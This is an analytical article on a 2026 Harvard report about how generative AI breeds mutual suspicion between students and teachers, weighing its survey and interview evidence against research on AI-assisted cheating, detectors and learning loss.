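# The 2026 Harvard Report on AI Suspicion Between Students and Teachers

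## The report and how the study was done

*An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook* (2026) examines how generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text or solves problems on request, affects relationships between students and teachers in American schools. Beck Tench, Emily Weinstein and Carrie James wrote it, with Allison Starks and Sara Konrath, for the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard's Graduate School of Education. They mainly argue that schools' preoccupation with cheating hides a more consequential problem, which they call two-way suspicion: students and teachers each suspect the other of using AI, and trust between them can erode whether or not either did. The report draws on a national survey of teachers and principals and on interviews with educators and young people. It also offers five "plays," which are structured classroom conversations about AI, values and pressure.

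The report came out in late September 2026. ABC News's *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) and Prothero's *How AI Suspicions Are Undermining Student-Teacher Relationships* (2026), published in the trade newspaper Education Week, both covered it on September 30. The November date sometimes given for the report is that of a later magazine article, Ofgang's *3 Ways To Shift AI Mindset From Suspicion to Productivity* (2026), for which Tench explained the findings.

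The Center for Digital Thriving studies how people, especially young people, live with technology, and makes materials meant to help them live with it well. It opened in mid-October 2023 with founding grants from Susan Crown Exchange and Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's organization, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With Two Big Supporters, a New Research Center Will Help Kids Thrive* (2023). The Center is based at Project Zero, a long-established research group within the education school. Weinstein, a psychologist, is the Center's executive director. James, a sociologist, is its managing director and also co-directs Project Zero. The two wrote an earlier book on teenagers and technology, *Behind Their Screens*, according to James's Harvard Graduate School of Education profile. Tench, a designer and researcher, was the principal investigator.

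In 2024 the Center secured more than $1 million to start its research on AI. The report recommends some of the Center's own work, which has some bearing on how to read it. Three of the changes of attitude it recommends come from a training course the Center runs for educators. Tench and colleagues studied the problem and also developed the plays meant to address it, though they did so with educators and young people and give the plays away free.

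### Generative AI, homework and AI detectors

A chatbot composes its answers using a statistical model of a very large body of existing writing. In an article that Stuff (2026) and Fortune (2026) both ran, an assistant professor of school psychology described how a student can use one for homework. The student pastes in the assignment and almost immediately gets a five-paragraph essay, a lab summary or a response to the reading, and can ask for a plainer version if the result seems too polished. The same article cites a College Board survey in which 84% of high school students said they had used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. That figure covers every kind of use, from checking an explanation to handing in a chatbot's essay.

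Students could always get unauthorized help, but copying left an original that a teacher or plagiarism checker could find and compare with the essay, and paying someone to write cost money. Generative AI usually produces new text each time, so there is no original to find, and it costs almost nothing. Teachers can therefore infer much less than before from a finished essay about who wrote it. Universities face the same difficulty. Palmer (2026), in *What’s Really Fueling Higher Ed’s AI “Witch Hunt”?*, describes how academics had for decades treated written work as the measure of a scholar's depth and originality, until machines could imitate good writing.

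Besides the ability to catch rule-breakers, teachers lose homework as a way to find out what a class has understood and what to teach next. Brookings (2026) points out that when AI does the work, teachers have no accurate way to gauge a student's learning or to support it.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and school systems had to respond before anyone knew much about its effects. RAND's *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (2024) describes the release as a major advance that left educators unsure whether the tools would change teaching or improve learning. Some districts blocked chatbots on school wifi and devices. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Education, a researcher recalled that districts later lifted the bans because they did not work, and that schools also considered spending heavily on AI detectors. Restrictions have since returned in some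 places. In September 2026, New York City's public schools began a moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, while high school students are to get AI literacy classes twice a year.

An AI detector is software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Unlike a plagiarism checker, it has no matching source to search for, so it compares features of the text, such as how predictable the word choices are, with what is typical of machine and human writing. It outputs a probability or a flag, which is weaker evidence than the copied web page a plagiarism checker can find. Students can also use other software to rewrite AI-written text so that it sounds more human.

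Schools vary in how they check for AI use. Broward County's district in Florida gives its teachers Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that now includes an AI detector. According to NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025), the district's two international programs don't require schools to use detection software when authenticating students' work, but the district chose to provide it as one tool for doing so. A literature teacher told NPR that he treats a detector's result as "a jumping off point" for talking with the student. Education Week (2025) describes a school where a teacher who suspects AI use also discusses it with the student and may let the student redo the assignment. Even these gentler approaches begin with a teacher doubting that the student did the work.

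### The survey of teachers and principals

More than 1,000 US public school teachers and principals answered the survey in April and May 2025. Tench and colleagues call it nationally representative, meaning the organizers choose and weight the sample so that its results reflect a whole national group.

The survey almost certainly drew its respondents from panels run by RAND, a nonprofit research organization. RAND's website lists a Harvard survey called *Educator AI Policies and Challenges Survey, Spring 2025*, whose respondents were members of the American Teacher Panel and the American School Leader Panel. The sponsor, season, two groups and subject all match those of the report's survey. This is a strong inference rather than a confirmed identification, because the listing does not name the report. The listing describes the survey's focus as school policies on AI and educators' views and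 use of AI, and does not mention trust or suspicion. This affects how much of the report's argument about relationships can be attributed to survey answers rather than interviews.

The two panels consist of more than 25,000 teachers and 8,000 principals who have agreed to take several online surveys a year for small payments. Outside researchers can commission a survey. RAND's staff then program it, administer it and prepare the data, according to RAND's *About the American Educator Panels*. RAND recruits by probability sampling, which means it invites people chosen at random from a list. This guards against the main weakness of an open online poll, in which people with strong feelings are the most likely to respond.

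Pew Research Center used the teacher panel for a survey in autumn 2023, and its methodology for *What's It Like To Be a Teacher in America Today?* describes how the panel recruits teachers. The names come from a commercial list of public school teachers that probably underrepresents new teachers and those who have recently changed schools. Each selected teacher receives an invitation by courier with a $10 gift card, and about 30% join.

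Joining and answering are both voluntary, so the raw sample never quite resembles the profession, and RAND corrects for this with weights. Doan, Eagan and colleagues (2024), in *American Instructional Resources Surveys*, set out the procedure for a spring 2024 survey on the same two panels. In simplified form, each respondent's starting weight is

weight = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

where p₁ reflects the chance that an educator of this kind is in the panel, p₂ is the chance that RAND picks a given panel member for this survey, and p₃ is the estimated chance that someone invited will complete it. Take an invented case with chances of 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 2. The weight is 2,000, so that one teacher's answers count for 2,000 teachers. The statisticians then adjust the weights again until the sample matches national figures on traits such as experience, gender, race, school size and school poverty,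 and they trim extreme weights so that a handful of respondents cannot dominate.

The adjustment can be large, as these figures from the 2024 survey show:

| Group | Before weighting | After weighting | National figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers with under 10 years' experience | 24.2% | 33.7% | 34.5% |
| Hispanic teachers | 6.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Teachers in schools where over half of students qualify for free or reduced-price lunch | 44.6% | 52.5% | 52.8% |
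| Principals with more than a master's degree | 46.5% | 36.6% | 36.3% |

Weighting corrects only the imbalances that statisticians can measure. In Pew's survey, 41% of the eligible teachers sampled from the panel completed the questionnaire. Because 30% of those approached join the panel, roughly one in eight of those originally approached took part. Doan and colleagues had completion rates of 55.4% among teachers and 30.7% among principals. If educators who are troubled by AI are more likely to complete a questionnaire about it than colleagues of the same age, race and school type, weighting on those traits will not remove the bias. Recruiting people to a general panel before they know what later surveys will ask reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

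Sampling error is a smaller worry. Pew's survey of 2,531 teachers had a margin of error of plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. A sample of about 1,000 with similar weighting would have a margin of nearly 4 points, and a wider one for principals alone or for any question that only some respondents answered. RAND's listing shows no available data from the Harvard survey, so other researchers cannot rerun the analysis or try different groupings.

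Within those limits, the survey supports claims about what US public school teachers and principals reported in spring 2025. It did not cover private schools, universities or students, so a teacher's account of what students do or feel is primarily evidence of the teacher's perception. A single round of questions also can't show a trend, which matters because opinion on AI changes quickly. Education Week (2026) reported a separate RAND survey in which the share of middle school students worried that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% that December. Among high school students, it rose from 55% to 65%. The Harvard survey took place during that period, and its report came out more than a year after the survey closed.

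### The interviews

The second part of the study consists of interviews with 12 educators and 31 people aged 15 to 19. According to ABC News, the student interviews took place from April through June 2026, a year after the survey, though its wording leaves open the possibility of other conversations with young people at other times. The survey and the student interviews therefore describe different school years. The students interviewed in 2026 had experienced newer software, and possibly newer school rules, than the teachers had when they were surveyed.

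Interviews can reveal things that a questionnaire would miss because its designers didn't think to ask about them. Some students told the researchers that they held back their best work because they feared being falsely accused of using AI. Interviews also let a researcher trace how this happens. A student who expects suspicion writes below their ability to avoid it, which gives the teacher a misleading picture of what the student can do. Suspicion could damage learning in this way even where nobody has cheated, and a few believable accounts are enough to establish that it happens.

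The interviews are not enough to establish how often these experiences occur. Even if the 31 young people had been a random sample of all Americans their age, the margin of error for an answer that half of them gave would be about 18 percentage points in either direction. The sample also includes only people who agreed to talk to researchers about AI, and people with a story to tell may be more likely to agree.

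The evidence on teachers' suspicion comes from a national sample, but the study's evidence on students comes only from interviews. Tench told Ofgang that students suspect teachers of using AI to grade papers, plan lessons and write recommendation letters. Because Tench and colleagues didn't survey a representative sample of students, their data can't show what share of American teenagers holds such suspicions or hides good work for fear of being flagged. Larger surveys of students are feasible, since the RAND figures on critical thinking came from questioning middle school, high school and college students directly.

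## The report's case that suspicion does more harm than cheating

Tench and colleagues call suspicion "a more consequential issue" than cheating on the basis of four findings: cheating dominates the conversation about AI in schools, detection has turned teaching into refereeing, teachers and students lack choice, and the two groups are losing sight of one another. The survey, which used a national sample, bears directly on the first finding. The other three appear to rest on a few dozen interviews, so the argument about suspicion draws on fewer people than the argument about cheating.

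### Cheating dominates the conversation

Among educators who had experienced a dilemma related to AI, 74% of teachers and 69% of principals described something related to cheating. A hurried reader could take this to mean that three-quarters of American teachers have a cheating problem, but the percentages leave out everyone who had no AI dilemma. The online summary by Tench and colleagues does not include the share who had one, and the figure for all teachers depends on it:

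share of all teachers = share with a dilemma × 0.74

If 40% of teachers had a dilemma, for example, 74% of that group would be about 30% of all teachers. The table below repeats the calculation for other hypothetical percentages, shown in the left-hand column.

| Share who had an AI dilemma (hypothetical) | Share of all teachers describing something cheating-related | Share of all principals doing so |
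|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 14% |
| 40% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 44% | 41% |
| 80% | 59% | 55% |
| 100% | 74% | 69% |

Another survey shows how much the choice of denominator can change a percentage. *Emerging Patterns of GenAI Use in K-12 Science and Mathematics Education* (2025) reports that 40% of educators had plagiarism issues, in a sample of 979 that included teachers who did not use generative AI themselves. This need not conflict with the Harvard survey's 74%, which covers only teachers who had a dilemma. If they made up 54% of the teachers in that survey, the 74% would also come to 40% of all its teachers. An exact match would be a coincidence, since the two surveys put different questions to different groups.

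The 5-point gap between teachers and principals may be due to chance. If 1,000 people answered, half of them teachers and half principals, and all of them had a dilemma to describe, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 5.6 percentage points. Fewer dilemmas or a less even split would make that margin wider.

"Cheating-related" is also a broad category. The word "described" suggests that educators gave examples, which the researchers then sorted by topic. If so, a teacher who agonized over whether to confront an honest student might be counted alongside one who caught a student handing in a chatbot's essay. The question probably also drew mostly bad experiences, since a teacher whose class used AI without incident had no dilemma to describe. The 74% therefore indicates how often cheating comes up when educators talk about hard situations involving AI, not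 how many students cheat. That is enough to support the first finding, which concerns what people talk about.

The young people also focused on cheating when they discussed AI at school, but they talked about secrecy, pressure and avoiding accusations. One high school freshman told the researchers that AI use was "not a secret anymore" because everybody was doing it. A student can believe that and still hide their own use from a teacher, who may not know what classmates know.

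### How a hunch becomes two-way suspicion

Most of the report's causal argument is in the second finding. It starts with what Tench and colleagues call AI-dar, a person's perceived ability to tell that AI has been used. For example, a teacher reads an essay, notices something that seems off, and suspects, rightly or wrongly, that the student used a chatbot.

Good work can be enough to make a teacher suspicious. A university educator wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about talking to colleagues and to middle and high school teachers and finding suspicion everywhere. The educator said that great student work, which used to bring pride or joy, is now met with skepticism. This is one person's impression from conversations, but it suggests that the students most likely to be suspected include those who have worked hardest.

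The teacher then can't prove the suspicion, because a chatbot's essay has no original to find. The student will find it hard to disprove, because an honest essay may look like a generated one and the student has to show that something did not happen. Some teachers will accept drafts or a spoken explanation of the argument, if the student can provide them, but persuading the teacher doesn't always end the matter.

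*What Teens Are Saying About AI* (2025), a Center for Digital Thriving memo based on discussions with ten teenage advisors, includes a case of this kind. One advisor described a friend whose teacher ran every essay through an AI detector. The detector put her essay at 75% AI, though the advisor said she had written all of it. She talked to the teacher, who understood, but she still had to change the essay significantly because it was for an Advanced Placement course, a college-level program with outside graders. The advisor thought the teacher wanted to keep those graders from flagging it. The account is secondhand, and the advisor was guessing at the teacher's motive. If it is accurate, the student had to give up her own version of the essay because strangers might later suspect her, even though her teacher believed her.

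In the report's metaphor, these disputes make the teacher a referee when they should be a coach. Players want a coach to see their weaknesses so that they can improve, but they have good reason to hide fouls from a referee and avoid anything that looks like one. A 16-year-old sophomore in the Harvard interviews called the situation "kind of like a hellscape for both students and teachers." Teachers may not want to be referees either. In *Amplifying Rural Educators' Perspectives* (2026), a study of rural American high schools, interviewees described detecting AI-written work as a new duty that they weren't confident they could perform.

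As Tench and colleagues found, some students respond by deliberately underperforming, for fear of a false accusation. This may sound like an overreaction, but it can be a sensible choice even where accusations are rare. Let *G* be what a student gains by writing at full strength, *L* what an accusation would cost, and *p* the amount by which strong writing raises the chance of one. Holding back pays when

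p × L > G

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a better essay earns a student two extra points, and that the student considers an accusation, with its stress and possible punishment, as bad as losing 100 points. The student then does better by holding back whenever strong writing raises the chance of an accusation by more than 2 percentage points. A story about one classmate could be enough to convince a student that the risk is that high. ASCD's *I Got Kicked Out of Class for Writing Too Well*, a first-person account from a graduate course, is the kind of story that might have this effect.

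Other students hide their AI use from adults because they learn to feel ashamed of it, according to Lydia Bach, a twelfth grader whom Good Morning America interviewed about the report. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a confusing chapter may hide that as carefully as another student hides a generated essay. Because teachers are trying to catch cheating, they learn mainly about that and not about harmless uses, which makes AI use in general look more dishonest than it is.

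Both responses leave the teacher knowing less about the class. A student who has held back all autumn has given the teacher a false idea of how they normally write, so if they hand in their best essay in January, the improvement looks like the work of a chatbot. Meanwhile, a student who does use a chatbot can ask it for plainer prose. Honest and dishonest students may then both submit competent, unremarkable essays. If they do, the teacher learns little from those essays and is suspicious of any strong one.

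This damage leads to more suspicion. According to the ASCD account, when educators don't take time to know their students, uncertainty can turn into suspicion before any conversation begins. A teacher who doesn't know how a student thinks has only the essay to go on, and may not recognize an unusual one as the student's work on a good day. More essays then seem suspicious, and more students have reason to be careful.

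Some steps in this cycle have better support than others. Students' own accounts establish that some of them underperform to avoid suspicion, and the report describes teachers developing hunches they can't prove. It is reasonable to infer that the resulting confusion leads to further suspicion, but researchers would have to follow the same students and teachers over a school year to show it. Interviews at one point in time can't show this or measure how strong the effect is. If two students in a class of 30 hold back a little, the teacher's picture of the class barely changes.

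### What students suspect of teachers

Students also suspect teachers of using AI for grading, lesson plans and recommendation letters. Tench told Ofgang that teachers and students therefore enter the classroom suspecting each other, which erodes the trust they need to teach and learn.

One teenager in the Center for Digital Thriving memo said that several teachers had openly told them they would use AI for the student's recommendation letter, to save time. The student would have preferred a letter from a person, because AI "doesn't know you on a personal level." Some of the teenage advisors thought their teachers were overworked and could see why AI would help. The advisors also distinguished between a lesson plan, which a teacher might reasonably produce with AI, and a letter that is supposed to describe a particular person. The memo ends the topic with the question of whether it is fair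 for adults to tell teenagers not to outsource tasks adults consider important while adults outsource tasks that matter to teenagers.

College students had raised a similar complaint earlier. Research from 2024 by Jiahui Luo of the Education University of Hong Kong found that students often resented the lack of "two-way transparency" about AI, according to a 2025 article on AI and trust that the National Education Policy Center reprinted. Luo's finding is about disclosure, but it is connected to the suspicion that Tench's term describes, because students who must be open about their own AI use and hear nothing about their teachers' have to guess.

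The phrase "two-way suspicion" makes the relationship sound more balanced than it is. A teacher who suspects a student usually suspects a breach of the rules and can start a process that ends in punishment. A student who suspects a teacher of grading with a chatbot may be objecting to something the school permits, and has little power to stop it. The student's suspicion is also about whether the teacher cares enough to read the work. This could plausibly affect effort, because a student who thinks software will grade an essay has less reason to write it personally. If the student then uses AI too, the teacher's suspicion becomes correct. The findings that Tench and colleagues summarize do not include evidence of that last step.

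### Pressure and lack of choice

The third finding is that teachers and students feel they have little choice about AI. Students described pressure to use it to keep up. One said, "I never was going to cheat, but now it feels like I have to." Some educators felt limited by their school's AI policy, whether it encouraged or restricted AI.

For teachers, this helps explain the report's subtitle, *Educators need agency, not just new rules*. A teacher may want to ban chatbots for first drafts but allow them for feedback, yet work in a school that has already decided both questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that some districts require teachers to build AI into the curriculum despite many teachers' misgivings. Uncertainty can also limit teachers. One rural educator in *Amplifying Rural Educators' Perspectives* was waiting for direction from the state or district before using generative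 AI in class at all. In any of these cases, the teacher may have to enforce or explain rules that someone else has set or has yet to set.

The student's remark about cheating is nearly identical to one in the Center for Digital Thriving memo of May 2025, where a teenager says "I never was going to use AI to cheat" and then describes feeling compelled to, so as not to be left behind. The two are probably versions of the same remark. If so, some of the report's student evidence dates from spring 2025, a year before the student interviews that ABC News described, and comes from a young person who was advising the Center. The memo drew on six 45-minute sessions with ten advisors in grades 9 to 12. They came from a wide range of backgrounds and from public, private, charter and home schools, but teenagers who agree to advise a research center on AI may have thought about it more than most.

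The longer version also makes the cause clearer. The teenager had been against AI, and still thought it better to do the work oneself, but wanted to be "on the even playing field" after discovering that many competitors were cheating with it. Another advisor felt pressure in English class to write as well as AI, and didn't think a 17-year-old could, because so many classmates used it for their papers. Both teenagers describe pressure from other students' use of AI, and neither mentions a teacher's suspicion. In these accounts, cheating harms students who would prefer to be honest.

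Classmates' polished essays put pressure on a student to write better than they can alone, while the fear of accusation puts pressure on the same student to write worse. Either way, the teacher doesn't get the student's own best work. Greater trust between teacher and student might relieve the fear of accusation, but a student who is losing out to classmates who cheat needs the cheating to stop, or at least to stop giving them an advantage.

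### Losing sight of one another

The fourth finding is that the signals teachers normally read disappear when students use AI. These include how a student writes, what questions the student asks, and how both change over time. Tench and colleagues compare teachers to Ted Lasso, the American in a television comedy who coaches a sport he doesn't know. When Lasso loses one of his players, he cares more about the lost relationship than the game. The report says teachers are losing their sense of who each student is.

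Teachers "don't get the questions that their students would normally ask them," Tench told Good Morning America, because students take those questions to chatbots. A 16-year-old junior told the researchers, "I don't usually go to my teachers. I kind of just go to Chat." People arguing over cheating tend to overlook this effect, which can occur without students breaking any rules. A student may get a correct explanation and understand the material better, but the teacher doesn't find out that the student needed it.

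If eight students in a class misunderstand the same step in solving an equation and three of them ask about it, the teacher can guess that others are confused and go over the step again. If all eight ask a chatbot at home instead, each may get a good answer, but the teacher moves on without knowing that the lesson failed and teaches it the same way to next year's class. Questions also give teachers and students a reason to talk, and teachers learn some of what they know about students from these small exchanges.

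Suspicion could be one reason students ask teachers fewer questions, since they may not want to admit confusion to someone who is judging their honesty. But the decline could also have happened without suspicion, because chatbots are available at midnight and don't lose patience. One of the teenagers in the Center for Digital Thriving memo took calculus questions to AI because the teacher was judgmental and made students feel stupid for asking. That relationship was already poor, and AI gave the student a way around it. The Center's researchers used this case to suggest that some teenagers may be outsourcing the teaching rather than their learning, as adults assume.

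The finding therefore mixes the effects of suspicion with those of AI use itself, which hides what students know even if nobody suspects anything. The report's main argument needs to keep these two causes separate. Brookings' *Trust and learning in the age of AI* (2026) emphasizes AI use, attributing teachers' poor view of their students to children's use of AI for schoolwork. Research on college teaching closely connects cheating with the difficulty of seeing what students have learned. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), which analyzes instructors' posts in online forums, interprets their worries about cheating partly as worries about a disruption to "how learning becomes visible." Someone who holds that view can accept the entire fourth finding and still conclude that schools should concentrate on cheating, because a chatbot's essay hides what a student knows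 whether or not the teacher trusts that student.

### Whether the study shows that trust is eroding

If trust is eroding, there was more of it before. Showing this directly would require a measure of trust from before students had chatbots, or at least the same measure at two points since. The educator survey was conducted only once, more than two years after ChatGPT's release, and the findings that Tench and colleagues summarize include no score for trust from any source. The claim that trust is eroding seems to rest on what people said in interviews about how their relationships had changed.

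Such accounts are evidence, because a teacher who has worked for 20 years can compare this year's students with earlier ones and may notice a change that no survey was designed to catch. But people tend to remember the past as better than it was, and talking about AI encourages them to blame it. Among students aged 15 to 19, the youngest may have had chatbots available throughout high school, so they have no earlier high school years to compare. Bach told ABC News that students and teachers had always clashed over trust and that AI had "enabled that to grow," which fits the report's argument but also suggests that some of the suspicion was there already. Other researchers have asked teachers directly whether AI has made them more distrustful, but a teacher can distrust an essay without having a worse relationship with the student who wrote it.

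The claim that suspicion is "more consequential" than cheating is harder still to establish, because the study didn't measure the harm of either. It has no estimate of how much learning students lose when they hand in generated work, or of how much they lose when a teacher distrusts them. The Harvard Graduate School of Education's own publicity makes a milder claim in the title *The AI Cheating Crisis in Schools Isn’t (Only) What You Think* (2026). The "only" in parentheses presents suspicion as a second problem that deserves attention, a claim the interviews support better.

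A serious argument for the stronger version remains, because suspicion affects more students than cheating does. Suppose five students in a class of 30 hand in AI-written essays and the teacher can't tell which five. Cheating directly harms the learning of only those five, but all 30 work under suspicion, including the 25 who have done nothing wrong. Suspicion could also outlast the cheating. If all five stopped, the teacher would have no reliable way of knowing and might go on doubting the whole class. On this reasoning, a school could reduce cheating and see little improvement in its classrooms.

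The numbers in that example are invented, and they don't measure how badly each student is affected. Twenty-five students might find a teacher's doubts mildly annoying while five fail to learn to write. The five who cheated also gave the teacher a good reason to be suspicious, so cheating caused at least some of the harm to the other 25.

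## The case for tackling AI cheating first

Some teachers would reverse the order and say that cheating causes the suspicion. Casey Cuny, a California English teacher with 23 years' experience, calls the cheating "off the charts" in Rock 102's *The rise of AI tools forces schools to reconsider*. "Anything you send home, you have to assume is being AI'ed," he says. If he is right, teachers' suspicion is a sensible reaction to what students hand in, and it will last as long as students can get credit for work they didn't do. A school that wanted to restore trust would then have to deal with the cheating first.

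People who take this view disagree about the remedy. Some want schools to detect and penalize AI use. Others want schools to supervise graded work, redesign assignments so that chatbots are less help, or keep generative AI out of younger students' classrooms. Both groups generally believe that students learn less when AI does their work, and that this would be harmful even in a school where nobody suspected anyone.

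### What students lose when AI does the work

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on this question. The paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 math classes, from ninth to eleventh grade, took part at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The school places students in its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions.

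Bastani and colleagues described the procedure in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They held four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's math curriculum. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic on the board. Students then worked through practice problems, the only part that differed between groups. One group had their textbook and notes. A second had laptops with "GPT Base", a chat program similar to the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had "GPT Tutor", which ran on the same AI model but had hidden instructions to offer hints and withhold answers. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Finally, everyone took a closed-book exam without laptops, in which each problem closely resembled one they had practiced. Both the practice and the exam counted toward students' grades.

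The table shows average scores out of 100. The score for each of the two AI groups is the average of the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the software.

| Condition | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with GPT Base did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems and 17% worse on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better on the practice problems and about the same on the exam. The estimated exam loss for the GPT Base group is 5.4 points with a standard error of 2.2, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 point to nearly 10.

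GPT Base might have lowered exam scores by teaching students wrong methods, since it solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, or by letting them copy answers without doing the thinking. To distinguish between these explanations, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which the software often made mistakes with problems on which it rarely did. Its errors of logic, by far the most common kind, badly hurt practice scores but caused no clear additional loss on the matching exam problems. Students' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" The researchers concluded that students had mainly used it as a crutch. Newer chatbots make far fewer mistakes in high school math, which removes the problem of wrong methods but makes copying more tempting.

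The students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. A teacher who saw only their practice work would not have known either, because it was better than the work of students who later beat them in the exam.

Nobody in this experiment cheated, because the researchers had provided the software. Teachers had no reason to suspect anyone, and the students still learned less. That supports the view that unearned work does harm apart from any damage to trust. But it also means the harm came from how students used AI and didn't depend on breaking a rule. A school that allowed unrestricted chatbot use for homework would have less cheating by its own definition, but its students might lose just as much learning.

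The experiment covered one subject in one school, and students took each exam straight after practicing, so it can't show what a year of such use would do. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that they tested one tool with fairly simple instructions and that long-term effects need much more research (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*).

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) looked for a similar effect in everyday study. They work for McGraw Hill, the company behind the online math program ALEKS, and analyzed ten years of ALEKS records. They compared word problems, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that use an interactive graph, which are harder to give to one. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on the word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter, or 26.9% over eleven quarters.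 It fell by 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change in fifth grade.

Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also examined placement tests, because students who spent less time could have become more efficient. They concluded that students were building less knowledge. They inferred the link to AI from which problems changed and when, since the records don't show whether a student had a chatbot open. One of the researchers told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same thing might be happening in "writing, science, everything," but the math records can't be used to test that.

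Using AI doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, some with AI and some without. The students with AI scored higher on a test they took afterward without help, and still had a smaller advantage a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information. The gain lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

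None of these studies shows what would happen if an American school gave its students an AI tool. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, summarizes a Stanford review that found more than 800 relevant papers, including only 20 strong studies of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested an AI tool for students in a US elementary, middle or high school. Most of the studies of students covered short-term use, and they often measured performance while students still had the AI or just afterward. Even so, Barnard and colleagues write that in the early results, tools that guide students through the reasoning seem more likely to produce lasting learning than tools that supply answers.

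People who want to tackle cheating first have experimental evidence of the harm they worry about, though much of it comes from abroad or from universities. Tench and colleagues have no comparable experiment showing that a teacher's suspicion lowers a student's achievement, but that doesn't settle which harm is greater.

### Detection and penalties

The argument for catching and punishing cheats begins with fairness. Grades help decide who gets into an honors class or a selective college, so a student who earns a B can lose out to one who gets an A for a chatbot's work. In a Fordham Institute survey of 1,000 high school students and 1,000 recent graduates, 57% agreed that AI lets students get good grades without doing any real work, and 58% agreed that it has made homework meaningless. Hess (2026), a longtime commentator on education policy, describes the think tank's survey in *Schools of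 Distraction*. He blames a culture of corner-cutting and distraction that schools have allowed to develop around classroom technology.

A grade also certifies a student's work to people outside the classroom. In the Broward County programs that use Turnitin, teachers must confirm that work is the student's own before sending it to outside reviewers. A teacher who signs off on a chatbot's essay, even with kind motives, has given those reviewers false information.

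Some people harmed by AI detection still accept this duty. In Teachers & Writers Magazine's *Humanizing Education*, a student describes how a professor's detector labeled an honest paper "0% Human Generated." The student argues that the professor was right to pursue the case, because educators are responsible for enforcing the AI policies they set at the start of a course. The student objects to the quality of the software and the distrust that wrong accusations create.

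Detectors are already common. In a 2025 national survey of public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, 43% said they used them regularly and another 27% had tried them (DeJager, 2026, *84% of students use AI for homework*). These figures don't show how many teachers punish students because of a result. A teacher who gives an automatic zero would count as a user, and so would John Grady, the literature teacher who told NPR that a flag gives him a way into a conversation.

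The companies that make AI detectors also argue for detection, but they have a financial interest in it. Turnitin and Pangram sell to schools and colleges, which are likely to buy more when they are more worried about undetected AI use. Such companies' claims about how much students cheat, or how well their software works, need independent confirmation.

Penalties are also supposed to deter. Let *g* be what a student gains by handing in a generated essay, *L* the cost of a penalty, *c* the chance that a cheating student receives one, and *h* the chance that an honest student receives one by mistake. A student who thinks only about the consequences does better by being honest when

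(c − h) × L > g

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penalty is as bad as losing 100 points and a generated essay gains a student 10. If the teacher catches 30% of cheats and wrongly punishes 2% of honest students, cheating raises the risk of punishment by 28 percentage points, and the expected loss of 28 points outweighs the gain. But if students learn to disguise generated text, so that the teacher catches only 8% of cheats while still punishing 2% of honest students, the expected loss falls to 6 points and cheating becomes worthwhile. False accusations are therefore not only unfair but also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the advantage of being honest.

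City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, cites grading practices in its case for a tougher approach. Some districts require teachers to give a minimum grade even when students have earned less, a practice South Carolina legislators have proposed banning. Where the lowest possible grade is 50, a failed essay lowers a student's overall grade much less than a zero would, so *L* is smaller. The magazine warns that without broad cultural change, schools will in effect reward cheating.

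Parents can weaken penalties too. Education Next's *From Crib Sheets to AI Cheats, Everyone’s Doing It* describes a case the New York Times covered in 2002. A teacher failed students for copying parts of a project from the internet, and a coalition of parents tried to force the teacher to pass them. The article suggests that education reformers have never bothered to confront cheating, perhaps because they assume it will always exist. On this view, AI has made their long-standing inaction more harmful.

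Tench and colleagues answer that detection turns teachers into referees and gives honest students a reason to hide their best work. Sharkey (2026) makes a similar point in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* about colleges that automatically scan every submission. Sharkey, who teaches college students, accepts that institutions need to know whether students are learning, but she worries that students who think their instructor mainly wants to catch them will ask "Will this look suspicious?" when they should be asking what they have learned. Detectors also make mistakes, at rates that vary widely between products. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center told Education Week that schools should never assume a flag is right.

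A gentler policy, such as letting a suspected student redo the assignment, answers some of these objections but loses much of the deterrence. If the worst that can happen to a student who cheats is having to write the essay everyone else had to write, *L* is close to zero. The redo may still be worthwhile because the student does the work, but the school would need something other than fear of punishment to discourage cheating on the next essay.

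### Supervised assessment

Supervised assessment, in which students do the work that counts while a teacher watches, is attractive because the teacher doesn't have to guess who wrote an essay. It makes *c* very high without much need for detectors, and it nearly eliminates *h*, because the teacher has seen honest students write their own essays. Cuny has chosen this option, and his students now do most of their writing in class.

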